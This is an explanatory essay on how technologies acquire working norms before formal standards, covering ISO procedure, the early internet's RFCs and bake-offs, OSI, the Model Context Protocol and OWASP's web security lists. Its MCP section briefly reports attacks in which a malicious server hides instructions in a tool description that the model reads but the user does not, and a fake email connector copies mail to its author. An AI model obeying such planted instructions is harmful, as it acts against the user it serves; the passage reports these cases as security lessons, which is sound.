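# How fast-moving technologies acquire working norms before formal standards exist

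## What a working norm is, and why formal standards come later

A standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as the width of a railway track, the thread of a screw or the test a steam boiler must pass. Most industrial standards are voluntary. Yates and Murphy, in *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting*, trace them to the engineering societies of the nineteenth century, whose committees led to today's standards bodies, which have set procedures for proposing, agreeing and publishing standards. Two of the best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

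New technologies usually come into use before formal standards for them exist. Engineers connected the early internet, defended websites against attack and moved companies' computing into rented data centres for years before a recognised body had published usable rules. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are now in a similar position. ISO and IEC have issued general standards on managing AI, but methods for testing the newest models come mostly from the companies that build them, industry groups and government institutes.

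### From habit to law

Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, define norms as "expectations of proper behavior by actors with a given identity". An engineer's habit of backing up a database every night becomes a norm of the profession once other engineers would think less of a colleague who skipped the backup. A working norm is a practice that most competent practitioners expect of each other, though no recognised standards body has issued it. Publishing a rule does not by itself create a norm. Finnemore and Hollis stress that a norm's success depends as much on who accepts it, and where, when and how they do so, as on its wording.

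ISO and IEC define a standard, in the formal sense, as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli use the word more broadly, for rules that expert bodies set on the quality or performance of a practice, procedure or product, whether or not those rules are legally binding. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, quote both definitions and adopt the narrower one because the broader one covers too many kinds of document to analyse together. The broader definition is still a useful reminder that many kinds of rules fall between habit and formal standard.

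Three terms are needed for that middle ground. A template is one organisation's own published practice, written so that others can copy it. The main example in AI is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. A de facto standard is a specification or practice that became standard through wide use, without formal approval. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of CUDA, the chipmaker Nvidia's software platform, which was at one point all but indispensable for training advanced models. A consortium is a group of companies or other members that writes shared rules outside the recognised standards bodies. Examples are the Frontier Model Forum, an alliance of leading AI developers, and MLCommons, which builds performance and safety tests for AI systems.

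Regulators can make a voluntary standard compulsory by citing it in legislation. The European Union also has a milder option, the harmonised standard. Once the EU has officially cited one, the authorities presume that a company following it complies with the matching law. Moving from voluntary rules to law can take years. Yates and Murphy describe how the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia investigated exploding riverboat boilers and published voluntary boiler rules in 1836, and these became law in 1852.

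High-level principles such as fairness or transparency are hard to place on this scale, because they can be widely accepted and still leave an engineer with no idea what to do. Mueller and Yoo treat standards as the way to turn principles into steps that someone can check. They also warn lawyers that engineers use the word "standard" differently. In legal usage a "standard" is open-ended ("drive reasonably") and a "rule" is exact, so an engineer's standard is much closer to a lawyer's rule.

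### Four problems, and one important difference

Roberts and Ziosi, drawing on earlier work by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, sort standards by the problem they address.

- **Technical connection.** Two railways with different gauges cannot run each other's trains.
- **Transactions.** Common contract terms and procedures save organisations from bargaining afresh each time. Shared licences for open AI models and datasets do this job.
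- **Harm to outsiders.** Economists call such harms physical externalities, and pollution is the usual example. Safety and information-security standards belong here.
- **Conflicts between countries' rules.** A company selling in several jurisdictions may face different laws in each, and a common standard lets it satisfy them together.

Companies adopt connection standards with little prompting, because a product that will not connect does not sell. Faults in following the standard also show up in use. Gordon Bell, a veteran computer designer, wrote in ACM Queue in 2004 that a faulty implementation of an internet protocol fails to communicate. He contrasted this with the database language SQL and the Unix standards, where nobody had provided for testing whether different vendors' versions worked together. He thought those standards had become "little more than meaningless check-box requirements".

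A company that follows a safety standard pays for the precautions, while much of the benefit goes to people who may never be its customers. A product built without those precautions can also work well for a long time, so the omission may go unnoticed. Companies therefore usually need outside pressure, which Roberts and Ziosi say can come from regulation, reputation or commerce. A dominant buyer can apply commercial pressure by refusing suppliers who lack a certificate, as large retailers have done. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because companies in every sector use the same general-purpose models and no single customer has a large retailer's power over suppliers.

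Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, inside and outside the standards bodies. The interviewees said that few companies had adopted international AI standards, with the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 a partial exception, and that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the committees. The explanation offered was that an AI company can ship its product without any of these standards, whereas an internet company could not have done so without common protocols. The study focused on fairness in language models, which Roberts and Ziosi do not present as representative of all AI, but the argument about incentives does not depend on that case.

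Mueller and Yoo argue that voluntary standards are the most promising way to govern AI, since they have already governed the internet, mobile networks and cybersecurity. They point to Wi-Fi, which beat Bluetooth as the way to join local networks because it had better range and speed. Buyers could see those advantages for themselves, but they would have more trouble seeing which of two AI developers had tested its model more carefully. Mueller and Yoo concede that voluntary rules risk a race to the bottom, and they want government support to counter it.

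Connection standards don't always arrive smoothly either. Bell recalls that Microsoft and Netscape built incompatible browsers from the same original source. He also recalls rival versions of the Ethernet networking standard, which he blamed for a delay of at least five years. A company that hopes to lock in its customers has a motive to resist connection. The difference is still large, but it is one of degree.

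### How long a formal standard takes

The table shows ISO's stages, based on a training chart in *Opplæringstrinn II* by the Norwegian standards body Standard Norge and on ISO's published voting rules.

| Stage | What happens | Voting time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies on the relevant committee vote on whether to start. A simple majority must agree, and at least five must actively support the project and nominate experts. | 12 weeks by default |
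| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a working draft. | None |
| Committee | The committee seeks consensus on the draft, or skips this stage. | 8 weeks, or up to 16 |
| Enquiry | ISO's national members vote on the draft international standard. | 8 weeks for translation, then 12 |
| Approval | Members vote yes or no on a final draft. ISO skips this stage by default. | 8 weeks |
| Publication | ISO prepares and issues the text. | None |

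According to the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, other standards bodies follow broadly the same sequence. On ISO's default path, the committee has 24 months to reach the enquiry draft and up to 36 months to publish. The shortest path, which goes straight from proposal to enquiry, takes about nine months. Roberts and Ziosi give 18, 24 or 36 months as the usual tracks. According to an older ISO planning sheet, a draft needs two thirds of the committee's participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against to pass the two late votes.

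ISO's official timeline also understates how long a standard takes, because it starts only once the proposal has passed. If the subject is new to ISO, someone must first persuade the members to create a committee for it, according to ISO's guidance on new work. If members had approved a project on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a standard on the 36-month track would have been due in November 2025.

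### What fills the time

Voting accounts for little of the time a formal standard takes. After the proposal, the default ballots and the translation period add up to about 36 weeks even if a committee uses all of them, less than a quarter of a three-year project. Committees spend the rest of the time drafting and arguing.

One reason formal standards come late is that a committee cannot agree on what its members do not yet know. Researchers have studied bias for years in systems that sort people into categories, such as those that rank job applicants, and they have well-tested ways to measure and reduce it. These measures fit language models badly because the models produce text, for any purpose. An ISO/IEC specification on treating unwanted bias appeared in 2024, well after language models had reached the mass market, and it does not deal specifically with them. That same year, the US standards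 agency NIST judged that standards for techniques that explain a model's answers still needed "significant foundational work" (cited in Mueller and Yoo).

Consensus is also slow because participants come and go. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described newcomers reopening questions that a committee had almost settled. One estimated that a new participant needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process, which is as long as ISO's quicker projects last. Some said that efforts to widen participation, which Roberts and Ziosi call desirable, had slowed the work further.

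Money also helps explain why formal standards come later. Yates and Murphy recount a dispute around 1900 over American specifications for steel rails. Critics complained that steelmakers dominated the committee at the expense of the railways, which had to buy the rails. The chairman, William Webster, replied that the manufacturers came to the meetings and the other engineers were too busy. The American Society for Testing Materials, which grew out of that group in 1902, ruled that producers could never outnumber consumers and independent experts combined. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described a similar imbalance in AI, between people whom large technology companies pay to work 80 hours a week on standards and civil-society experts who struggle to find five. Balance rules protect the resulting standard, but they also let opposing interests delay it, and researchers have since measured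 this delay in internet committees.

ISO has a fast track, and a procedure by which an outside organisation can submit its own specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi think both are still slow compared with the pace of AI, and that the lighter scrutiny invites corporate capture. They would prefer the formal bodies to keep to "trailing-edge" problems, where practice has settled, and leave "leading-edge" technical detail to consortia and government AI institutes.

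### Clark's trough

David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who was the internet's chief protocol architect for most of the 1980s, gave the best-known account of why standards are hard to time. In an email printed in Bell's ACM Queue article, recalling a talk from 15 to 20 years earlier, Clark wrote that "Standards setting sits in a boring trough between two exciting peaks." The first peak is technical innovation and the second is the billion-dollar investment or market. Before the trough, nobody understands the technology well enough to standardise it. Once investors see the opportunity, they will not wait, and Clark thought no committee could then work fast enough to satisfy them.

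*Problems with Standardization*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Calgary, describes two ways to mistime a standard. One that comes too early is bad because its designers understood too little, and people ignore one that comes too late because they have already invested in something else. The Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) project had something of both problems. Its designers set out to create a complete set of networking standards before there were working systems, while the rival internet protocols, TCP/IP, grew out of a network that already ran. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* recounts that by the time the official standards were ready, TCP/IP was on its way to eclipsing them.

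This argument rests on experience, so it deserves some caution. Meek (1996), in *Too Soon, Too Late, Too Narrow, Too Wide, Too Shallow, Too Deep*, complained that people who discuss why standards succeed have plenty of anecdotes and hardly any general principles. Clark was also thinking of connection standards, where lateness means that incompatible equipment is already in place. When a safety standard is late, a company can usually still add the precaution, but by then it has its own procedures and people whose job is to defend them.

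AI is a hard case for the argument because the two peaks overlap. Companies were selling language models to millions of people while researchers were still working out how to test them. There is already some sign that formal AI standards are late. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees blamed the low uptake of these standards partly on the guidance that consortia and government institutes had already issued on the same subjects. Weak incentives would also lead to low uptake, and the interviews are not enough to separate the two causes.

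### How working norms form

People who cannot wait for a formal standard can get a rule into use in several ways, and the same norm often goes through more than one of them.

- Practitioners write down a method that already works and invite others to copy and correct it, as the early internet's engineers did.
- Specialists pool what they know about failures, in the manner of web security's shared lists of common flaws.
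- One company publishes a template and others copy it, which happened in cloud computing and is happening with frontier safety frameworks.
- Companies set up an industry body, pay for it and vote on common rules.
- A gatekeeper, meaning a party such as a browser maker or card network that can shut others out of a market or service, makes the norm a condition of entry, or a large buyer writes it into contracts.
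- Lawmakers or a formal standards body take over a norm that practitioners have already tried.

Anyone deciding whether to trust a norm, however it arose, should ask who wrote it, because the authors may simply be the people who turned up, as Webster's steelmakers were. It also matters what evidence the authors had, especially whether anyone had used the practice before recommending it, and who checks that companies follow it. Equipment does much of the checking for a connection standard, but a safety norm needs a person with access and a reason to look. Someone must also be able to change the norm. A practice written for last year's models may be useless for this year's, but if only the company that wrote it can revise it, that company can also weaken it.

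## Writing down practice that already works: the early internet

In 1968 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) commissioned the ARPANET, an experimental network to link computers at four research sites in California and Utah. A contractor, BBN, built the small machines that would carry data between the sites. Nobody had worked out the protocols, the rules the large computers at each site would follow to exchange messages. That job fell to a handful of people, most of them graduate students, who had no charter and kept expecting professionals to take over.

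Over the next twenty years, these people and their successors turned informal notes into a set of rules. Someone wrote a note, several teams built programs from it and tested them against each other, and an editor eventually compiled what had worked.

### A note that nobody had to obey

Steve Crocker, a graduate student at UCLA when the notes began, later described their origin in *The Request for Comments Reference Guide* (Reynolds and Postel, 1987). He was afraid of offending the official protocol designers, whoever they turned out to be, and lay awake choosing humble words. He labeled each note a "Request for Comments" (RFC). The ground rules were that "anyone could say anything and that nothing was official".

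Steve Crocker (1969) put these rules in writing that April in *Documentation Conventions*, the third note in the series. He asked for notes that were "timely rather than polished". An author could offer an opinion without examples, a technique without background, or a question without an answer, and a note could be as short as one sentence. Anyone at any site could write one. Each note needed a serial number, a date, a title and the author's name and affiliation, and the author sent it to six people. Crocker gave two reasons for keeping the requirements so light. First, readers tend to treat anything in writing as authoritative, and he wanted people to discuss ideas that were not authoritative. Second, writers hesitate to publish unfinished work.

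The group wrote its notes under a deadline. BBN's first machine reached UCLA on 30 August 1969, and by 21 November the students could show ARPA's managers a remote login from UCLA to SRI, another of the four sites. In December Larry Roberts of ARPA told them that their first design was not ambitious enough, and they started again. The notes were unofficial, but ARPA was the group's customer and could reject its work.

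### Testing against other people's programs

In October 1971 representatives of every site met at MIT and tried to log in to one another's computers. One site was down, but almost all the other connections worked.

Engineers later used the same method on TCP and IP, the protocols that still carry most internet traffic. In *TCP and IP Bake Off*, Jon Postel (1987) explained that while the specifications were still changing, a team could find out whether its program was correct only by running it against other teams' programs and arguing about the results. These arguments were as likely to change the specification as the program. Four teams demonstrated their programs in Virginia in December 1978, six met in California the following month, and a third round took place over the network in April 1980.

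Postel's score sheet for the 1980 round rewarded more than basic success. A program could earn 20 points for each other team's program it held a full conversation with, 10 of them for doing so through a "flakeway", a gateway that deliberately dropped, corrupted and reordered data. A team earned 30 points for crashing an opponent with messages that the specification allowed, 20 for crashing one with messages that broke the rules, and 10 for the best excuse.

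Jack Haverty (2014), in *notable "bakeoffs"*, recalled that Postel used bake-off results to make the written TCP specifications match the working programs as closely as possible. The Defense Department wanted a fixed text to adopt as a military standard, so the tests also prepared the protocol for formal approval. Bake-offs are good at exposing sentences that two teams have read differently, but much worse at exposing a flaw that every team shares.

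### From notes to a rulebook

By 1987 the series had reached number 999. Companies building internet software had to work out which notes still applied, and they made mistakes. In October 1989 a working group published two volumes of corrections and requirements, RFC 1122 for the protocols that move data and RFC 1123 for applications such as email. Braden (1989), who edited the first volume, *Requirements for Internet Hosts*, thanked contributors who had written three million bytes of email over 18 months.

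Much of the content was already in the older specifications. The group repeated a rule when a past program had got it wrong and caused trouble. Braden marked each requirement MUST if it was absolute, SHOULD if an engineer might set it aside after weighing the consequences, and MAY if it was optional. He also included the reasoning for many of the rules because he thought a bare list would be dangerous. Without the reasons, a reader could not tell which requirements mattered most or when it was sensible to depart from one.

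Braden admitted that most existing programs failed the requirements in some way. So the rulebook described what experienced people had learned to do rather than what the average company did, and the group expected everyone else to catch up. The process had taken twenty years from the first note, far longer than ISO's three-year track, but engineers were running the network throughout.

By 1995, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group that has developed internet protocols since 1986, had a set of stages for approving protocols but no way to endorse other advice, such as rules for running a network. *Best Current Practices* (Postel, Li and Rekhter, 1995) created a separate series for that advice. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) then set out the requirements for each label.

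| Label | What a document needed under the 1996 rules |
|---|---|
| Informational | The series editor's agreement to publish. It did not need community consensus. |
| Proposed Standard | At least two weeks as a public draft, a final call for comments, and approval by the IETF's steering group. Usually no working program. |
| Draft Standard | At least six months as a Proposed Standard, successful use, and two independent programs that worked together on every feature. |
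| Internet Standard | At least four more months, with significant use and successful operation. |
| Best Current Practice | The same review as a Proposed Standard, with no later stages. |

Bradner wrote that network operators have different goals but need common guidelines to give users good service. He thought an operating practice, unlike a protocol, usually makes sense only if people adopt it fully and at once, so he did not ask for staged trials. He warned that documents describing these practices needed particular care because the IETF agreed on them faster. This matters to anyone using the internet as a model for safety procedures, because the IETF never applied its requirement for two working programs, the most admired part of its method, to its own operating advice.

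### Rough consensus and running code

David Clark, who described the trough between innovation and investment, also gave the IETF its motto. In a 1992 talk he rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code".

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how an IETF working group reaches consensus. The chair looks for unanswered objections instead of counting supporters. Suppose a group prefers a clumsy protocol X, and one member objects that protocol Y is more elegant and easier to program. The others agree that Y is more elegant, but reply that they already have working code much like X and that an untested design is riskier. If the chair judges that the group has really considered and answered the objection, the group goes ahead with X even if the objector still disagrees, though the objector can appeal.

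Resnick argues that a group with five people in favour and a hundred against might still have rough consensus, if the group has already answered every objection the hundred raise. Resnick also considers an objection unanswered if the objector gives up from exhaustion, or if two members agree to stop attacking each other's proposals. To gauge opinion in the room, a chair asks participants to hum for or against, which makes them hard to count.

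The method depends heavily on the chair's technical judgement. Resnick wrote because he thought many IETF decisions had become indistinguishable from votes and some chairs had little experience of leading large groups of volunteers.

"Running code" became a firm requirement at the Draft Standard stage. Two teams had to build the protocol separately, from different code bases, and show that their programs worked together on every option. Any feature that fewer than two teams had built had to be removed before the document could advance. This kept specifications small, since people who wanted a feature also had to find two teams willing to build it.

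Specifications could enter the standards track without meeting the rule, though it is often remembered as a condition of entry. Housley, Crocker and Burger (2011), in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels*, reported that the vast majority of specifications stopped at the first stage, so the rule was never applied to them. The IETF then merged the two upper stages and accepted widespread use as proof that programs worked together. A draft by Salz and Bradner (2026), also called *The Internet Standards Process*, would replace both sets of rules. Wide use is decent evidence that a protocol works, but much weaker evidence that a safety practice does.

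### The official rival

TCP/IP's competitor, OSI, had far better credentials. According to Russell's *The Internet That Wasn't* (2013), an international group whose first chairman was Vint Cerf submitted a networking protocol in 1975 to the telephone authorities' standards committee, which rejected it as too risky and untested. Cerf resigned and went to ARPA, where he and Bob Kahn developed TCP/IP with a small circle of the agency's contractors. Several of his former colleagues took their ideas to ISO, which set up the OSI committee in 1977.

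Any interested party could join, and their interests conflicted. Computer engineers wanted each packet to travel independently, while telephone engineers wanted "virtual circuits" that imitated a phone call. The committee put both into the standard. IBM, which already sold its own networking system, skillfully steered the discussion. Delegates even quarrelled over "you will comply" versus "you should comply", the kind of distinction that Braden's group later settled with three definitions. ISO published OSI's overall model in the early 1980s, and the individual protocols followed.

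Governments backed OSI anyway. In 1985 the US National Research Council recommended that the Defense Department switch to it from TCP/IP, which the department had created. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy only OSI-compliant computers from August 1990, but OSI still failed to replace TCP/IP. Louis Pouzin, a French networking pioneer who had worked with Cerf, observed in 1991 that official policies always recommended OSI, but that people found it easier and quicker to connect their systems with TCP products.

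Russell blames OSI's openness, which gave everyone a say, including people who gained from delay, whereas the internet's designers worked in an environment they could control. He also credits government support, which had nothing to do with good procedure. ARPA and another defence agency paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's old protocol, so its contractors had to switch or lose their connection. Companies could then use TCP/IP for free, while a manufacturer that wanted the OSI standards had to buy them from ISO on paper, one copy at a time.

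Dave Crocker, another early internet engineer, thinks Russell goes too far. In *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, Crocker (2026) replies that central funding did not mean central decisions, because the daily work was getting very independent people to agree. He credits rough consensus, early prototypes, free documents and a sense of urgency that OSI lacked, though he concedes that most internet work now takes years too. In his view, OSI's committees combined everyone's wish lists, while the internet's engineers kept only what the lists had in common. He describes OSI's decisions as unanimous. ISO's rules require only a large majority, but a committee that adopts both of two rival designs is acting as if it needed everyone's agreement.

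*The Business of Internetworking* (2022) covers the companies that both accounts tend to leave out. Start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco sold equipment to large organisations that urgently needed to connect their networks, and each new connection made the network more useful to the next customer.

TCP/IP had all these advantages at once, and it competed with OSI only once, so nobody can say how much each advantage counted. OSI's defeat is weak evidence that informal notes beat committees in general. ARPA's money and the free code probably did a good deal to spread TCP/IP quickly, while the testing made it work once people had it. Someone who copies the notes and the humming but cannot pay for free working software is copying only part of what succeeded.

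### What the route did badly

For a long time, the notes contained little about security, though Bob Metcalfe raised the problem as early as December 1973. He warned in RFC 602 that sites were using passwords outsiders could easily guess, and that high-school students had already broken in. Nobody was required to act on the warning, since the notes were open to any writer and were not binding.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine by exploiting weaknesses such as a fault in a common mail program and easily guessed passwords. It crippled thousands of computers. Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency had funded an emergency response centre, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. In January 1989 the internet's governing board issued RFC 1087, *Ethics and the Internet*, a short statement that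 condemned unauthorised access but gave administrators no technical instructions. Practical guidance came in July 1991, 22 years after the first RFC, with the *Site Security Handbook*, RFC 1244, which covered how to write a security policy and what to do after a break-in.

The testing method helps explain the gap. Postel's score sheet gave teams points for crashing each other with illegal messages, an early form of attack testing, but not for taking over an opponent's computer. The teams were colleagues and tried to do nothing worse than cause a crash.

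A second fault came from the best-known advice in the series, "Be liberal in what you accept, and conservative in what you send". Engineers call it the robustness principle, or Postel's principle, after the editor of the 1980 internet specification that contained an early form of it. Postel introduced it with a warning that people might interpret the specification differently. A tolerant program could keep working with one whose programmers had interpreted an ambiguous sentence another way, and this helped the young network grow.

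*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) describes what happens when programs tolerate each other's mistakes. Nobody tells the programmer about the error, so the faulty program spreads and every newcomer has to tolerate the fault too. For example, some widely used servers for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, dropped any connection whose opening message ended in an empty field, so the makers of browsers and other clients had to avoid sending one. Thomson and Schinazi argue that a protocol tends to settle into one of two states. If most existing programs are strict, a faulty newcomer fails at once and its maker repairs it. If most are lenient, faults accumulate and the real rules become whatever the installed programs accept.

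They would keep the part of the principle that protects a program from crashes and attacks, and drop the habit of quietly accepting bad input. They also want engineers to correct the specification when practice shows it to be wrong. Their successful example is BGP, the protocol networks use to tell each other about routes. Its specification told operators to cut the connection after an invalid message, but many used a milder response, such as ignoring the affected route. The IETF eventually wrote down the milder practice, with an exact action for each kind of error. This approach assumes that people can update their software, which is not true of every device.

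The engineers' confidence in their own methods also had a drawback. In July 1992, at the meeting where Clark coined the motto, several leaders suggested borrowing from OSI to relieve a shortage of internet addresses. Hundreds of engineers protested and, by Russell's account, sacked the leaders. The community designed its own replacement, IPv6, which carried about 1 percent of internet traffic in 2013.

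### The closest AI case: the Model Context Protocol

On 25 November 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Developers had been writing a separate connector for each pairing of application and tool. With MCP, the owner of a calendar or database runs a "server" that lists what the tool can do, and any application with an MCP "client" can let its model use the tool. Anthropic published working code along with the specification, as ARPA's researchers had done with TCP/IP.

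OpenAI adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in March 2025, and Google announced support the following month. In *One Year of MCP* (2025), the protocol's maintainers called it a de facto standard after less than a year. They had an interest in that conclusion, but adoption by Anthropic's two main rivals supports it.

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no rules for authorisation, which establishes what each user has allowed a program to do. The maintainers added some in March 2025, building on OAuth, the web's usual method for granting such permissions. They overhauled the rules in June, and Descope still compares later revisions with that overhaul in *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*. In November, according to the MCP changelog (2025), they let servers ask for extra permissions step by step instead of all at the start. The July 2026 version required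 clients to check the issuer of an authorisation response whenever the response named one. The Agentic AI Foundation says these changes make it less likely that a program will accept credentials from the wrong source. The maintainers revised the authorisation rules four times in sixteen months, while companies were already relying on the protocol.

Researchers reported flaws and attacks while the revisions were still under way. In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs showed that a malicious server could hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads but the user normally does not. In July the firm JFrog disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a popular helper program, that let a hostile server run commands on the user's computer. In September Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package posing as a connector for an email service, had been sending its author a hidden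 copy of every email.

Better authorisation rules do not solve all of these problems. In both the attack that Invariant Labs described and the email case, the user had given the server permission and every message could follow the specification, so two independent programs would have passed any bake-off. MCP is a connection standard that also creates a safety problem, and using it tests only whether programs can connect. Researchers demonstrated a serious attack on MCP within five months of its release, whereas the ARPANET's neglect of security took 19 years to cause a disaster.

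In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The existing maintainers kept control of the text, and the project's rules let its lead maintainers veto decisions. That gives individuals a little more power than Clark, who rejected "kings", would have liked. Anthropic can no longer withdraw or relicense the protocol alone, but the transfer does not make MCP a formal standard.

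The maintainers have been more willing to make large changes than the internet's engineers. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) called the July 2026 version the largest revision since launch. It removed the long-running sessions between client and server so that operators can spread requests across ordinary web servers. According to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, implementers had ten weeks between the release candidate and the final text to check the changes, a looser form of bake-off. Operators then had to migrate every server in production, according to Hyrax's *MCP 2026-07-28 Goes Stateless* (2026). The same release introduced a policy for retiring old features. This is close to the active maintenance that Thomson and Schinazi recommend, and it is much easier when a protocol is under two years old.

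### Starting a note series

Anyone documenting an emerging practice, in AI safety or any other field, can let anyone contribute, as Crocker did, but should label the status of the notes from the start. Otherwise, readers who see a number and a tidy format will assume more authority than the author intended. Bradner had to remind readers that many RFCs carried no endorsement and that no company should claim to comply with a draft.

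The founder also has to decide what evidence justifies the higher label. For a protocol, two independent programs are enough. For a procedure, such as a test for whether an AI model can help with a cyberattack, the nearest equivalent is for two organisations to run it separately on the same model, using only the written instructions, and compare their results. If the results disagree, the instructions are incomplete or the test is unreliable, and either problem should be found before anyone else adopts the procedure. Someone should also try to cheat the procedure, because agreement between two honest teams doesn't show whether a dishonest team could manipulate the result.

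Old notes need an end date that takes effect automatically. Under the 1996 rules, a draft left unchanged for six months was removed from the public directory. Specifications that stayed at the lower stages were supposed to be reviewed every year, but Housley and colleagues found that the reviews had not taken place. They saw no harm from this in internet protocols, which go out of date far more slowly than tests of AI models.

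Several signs suggest that a series is in trouble:

- Notes accumulate, but no one outside the author's organisation has tried the practice.
- The chair reports how many people agreed and cannot say how the group answered the objections.
- The text contains two ways of doing the same thing because neither camp would give way.
- Newcomers learn the real rules from colleagues or from other people's software, since following the document alone doesn't work.
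- People have raised the same warning more than once, and nobody has the job of replying.

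## Pooling knowledge of failures: web security lists and disclosure rules

A website with a security flaw, unlike a faulty internet protocol, usually works normally until someone attacks it, and its owner then has good reasons to keep quiet. Web security specialists therefore needed ways to learn from each other's failures. They began by naming and ranking the flaws they found, and later worked out rules for when someone who finds a flaw may publish it.

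### How volunteers rank web security risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit, founded in 2001, whose volunteers write free guidance on securing software. In 2003 it published the Top 10, a list of the most serious security risks in web applications, and it has revised the list every few years since. OWASP published the release candidate of the eighth edition on 6 November 2025 (Gooding, 2025). The top-ranked risk was Broken Access Control, which covers faults that let people see or change things they shouldn't. For example, someone might read a stranger's invoice by altering a number in the web address.

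OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* draws on test results for over 2.8 million applications, supplied by twelve named organisations, mostly firms that test or protect software, and several anonymous donors. The contributors sorted their findings by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a dictionary of weakness types kept by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. For each type, a contributor reported how many applications it had tested and how many had the weakness at least once. The share affected is the incidence rate. OWASP ignored repeats within an application because automated tools report every instance of a weakness, while human testers tend to report it once.

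OWASP then grouped the weaknesses into categories and estimated how dangerous each category was, using about 175,000 records of publicly known flaws. Most of these records include scores for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much damage that does. The scores come from two versions of a rating system with different scales, so OWASP weighted each version's average by the share of flaws it covered. For example, if 60 of 100 flaws had newer exploit scores averaging 8 and the other 40 had only older ones averaging 6, the weighted score would be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2.

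OWASP bases half of its risk calculation on how often a weakness turns up and half on these severity scores. The table compares four categories.

| Category | Average incidence rate | Place in the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Software Supply Chain Failures | 5.19% (release candidate) | 3 |
| Cryptographic Failures | 3.80% | 4 |
| Broken Access Control | 3.73% | 1 |
| Security Misconfiguration | 3.00% | 2 |

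Cryptographic Failures would rank above Broken Access Control if average incidence were the only criterion. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), a blog post with the same title as OWASP's document, reproduces the other scores for Broken Access Control: 7.04 for exploitability, 3.84 for impact, and a highest incidence rate of 20.15 percent. OWASP describes the category's 3.73 percent as the share of applications with at least one of its 40 weaknesses. That seems inconsistent with a highest rate above 20 percent, so the figure is probably an average across the 40 weaknesses, some of which are rare.

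OWASP fills only eight of the ten places from this data, because a new kind of flaw can take years to show up in test results. Someone first has to invent a test and build it into tools. Practitioners choose the other two risks in a survey, which 221 experts answered for this edition, according to *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*. Half of them ranked supply chain failures first, meaning flaws or malicious code in software that an application borrows from others. This category had the highest average incidence rate but few occurrences in the data, and OWASP attributes the low count to the difficulty of testing for it. The survey also put logging and alerting failures in ninth place.

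The decimals make the ranking look more exact than it is. The data come from firms that volunteered them and cover only applications whose owners paid for tests. Grouping the weaknesses into categories also takes judgement. In this edition OWASP moved server-side request forgery, a separate category in 2021, into Broken Access Control, and a different grouping could have produced a different order. OWASP spent several months on the categories and admits it could have spent longer.

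### From awareness document to checklist

OWASP calls the Top 10 "primarily an awareness document" but acknowledges that organisations have used it as a de facto standard since 2003. The list is short and free, and it is not seen as promoting a product. A buyer who knows little about security can write "no OWASP Top 10 flaws" into a contract, and the payment card industry's rules also cite OWASP.

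A clean result against the OWASP Top Ten covers less than most buyers would assume. The list's ten categories include 248 of the 968 weaknesses in MITRE's dictionary, about a quarter, though many of the others have little to do with websites. Some categories are also hard to test. A tool can detect that a program keeps no logs, but a tester has to interview staff and review how they handled real incidents to find out whether anyone acts on logs. Most testing cannot detect Insecure Design, another of the categories. OWASP discourages toolmakers from claiming full coverage "because it's simply untrue".

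The OWASP Top 10 has become harder to use as a testing standard as it has matured. *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by penetration testers at the security firm NVISO, points out that the categories have become broader and less concrete, with half of them now covering more than 30 weaknesses. Broad categories suit a training course, but two testers can both check for "injection" and do quite different work. OWASP tells anyone who wants a standard to use its Application Security Verification Standard instead, which consists of requirements that a tester can check one by one. Companies kept using the better-known Top 10 as a standard anyway, since they didn't need OWASP's permission.

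### One name for each flaw

Before 1999, security companies each used their own names for flaws, so a customer with two scanning tools could not easily tell whether both had found the same one. That year MITRE launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly known flaw a number. CVE-2021-44228 is the "Log4Shell" flaw that put a large part of the internet at risk in December 2021. Software makers and other authorised organisations issue the numbers for products in their own area. A separate list, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), classifies types of weakness rather than flaws in particular products.

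Companies adopted CVE numbers readily, as they usually do with standards that let products work together, because a tool that uses its own numbering is much less useful. But the US government has been the system's only funder throughout, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*.

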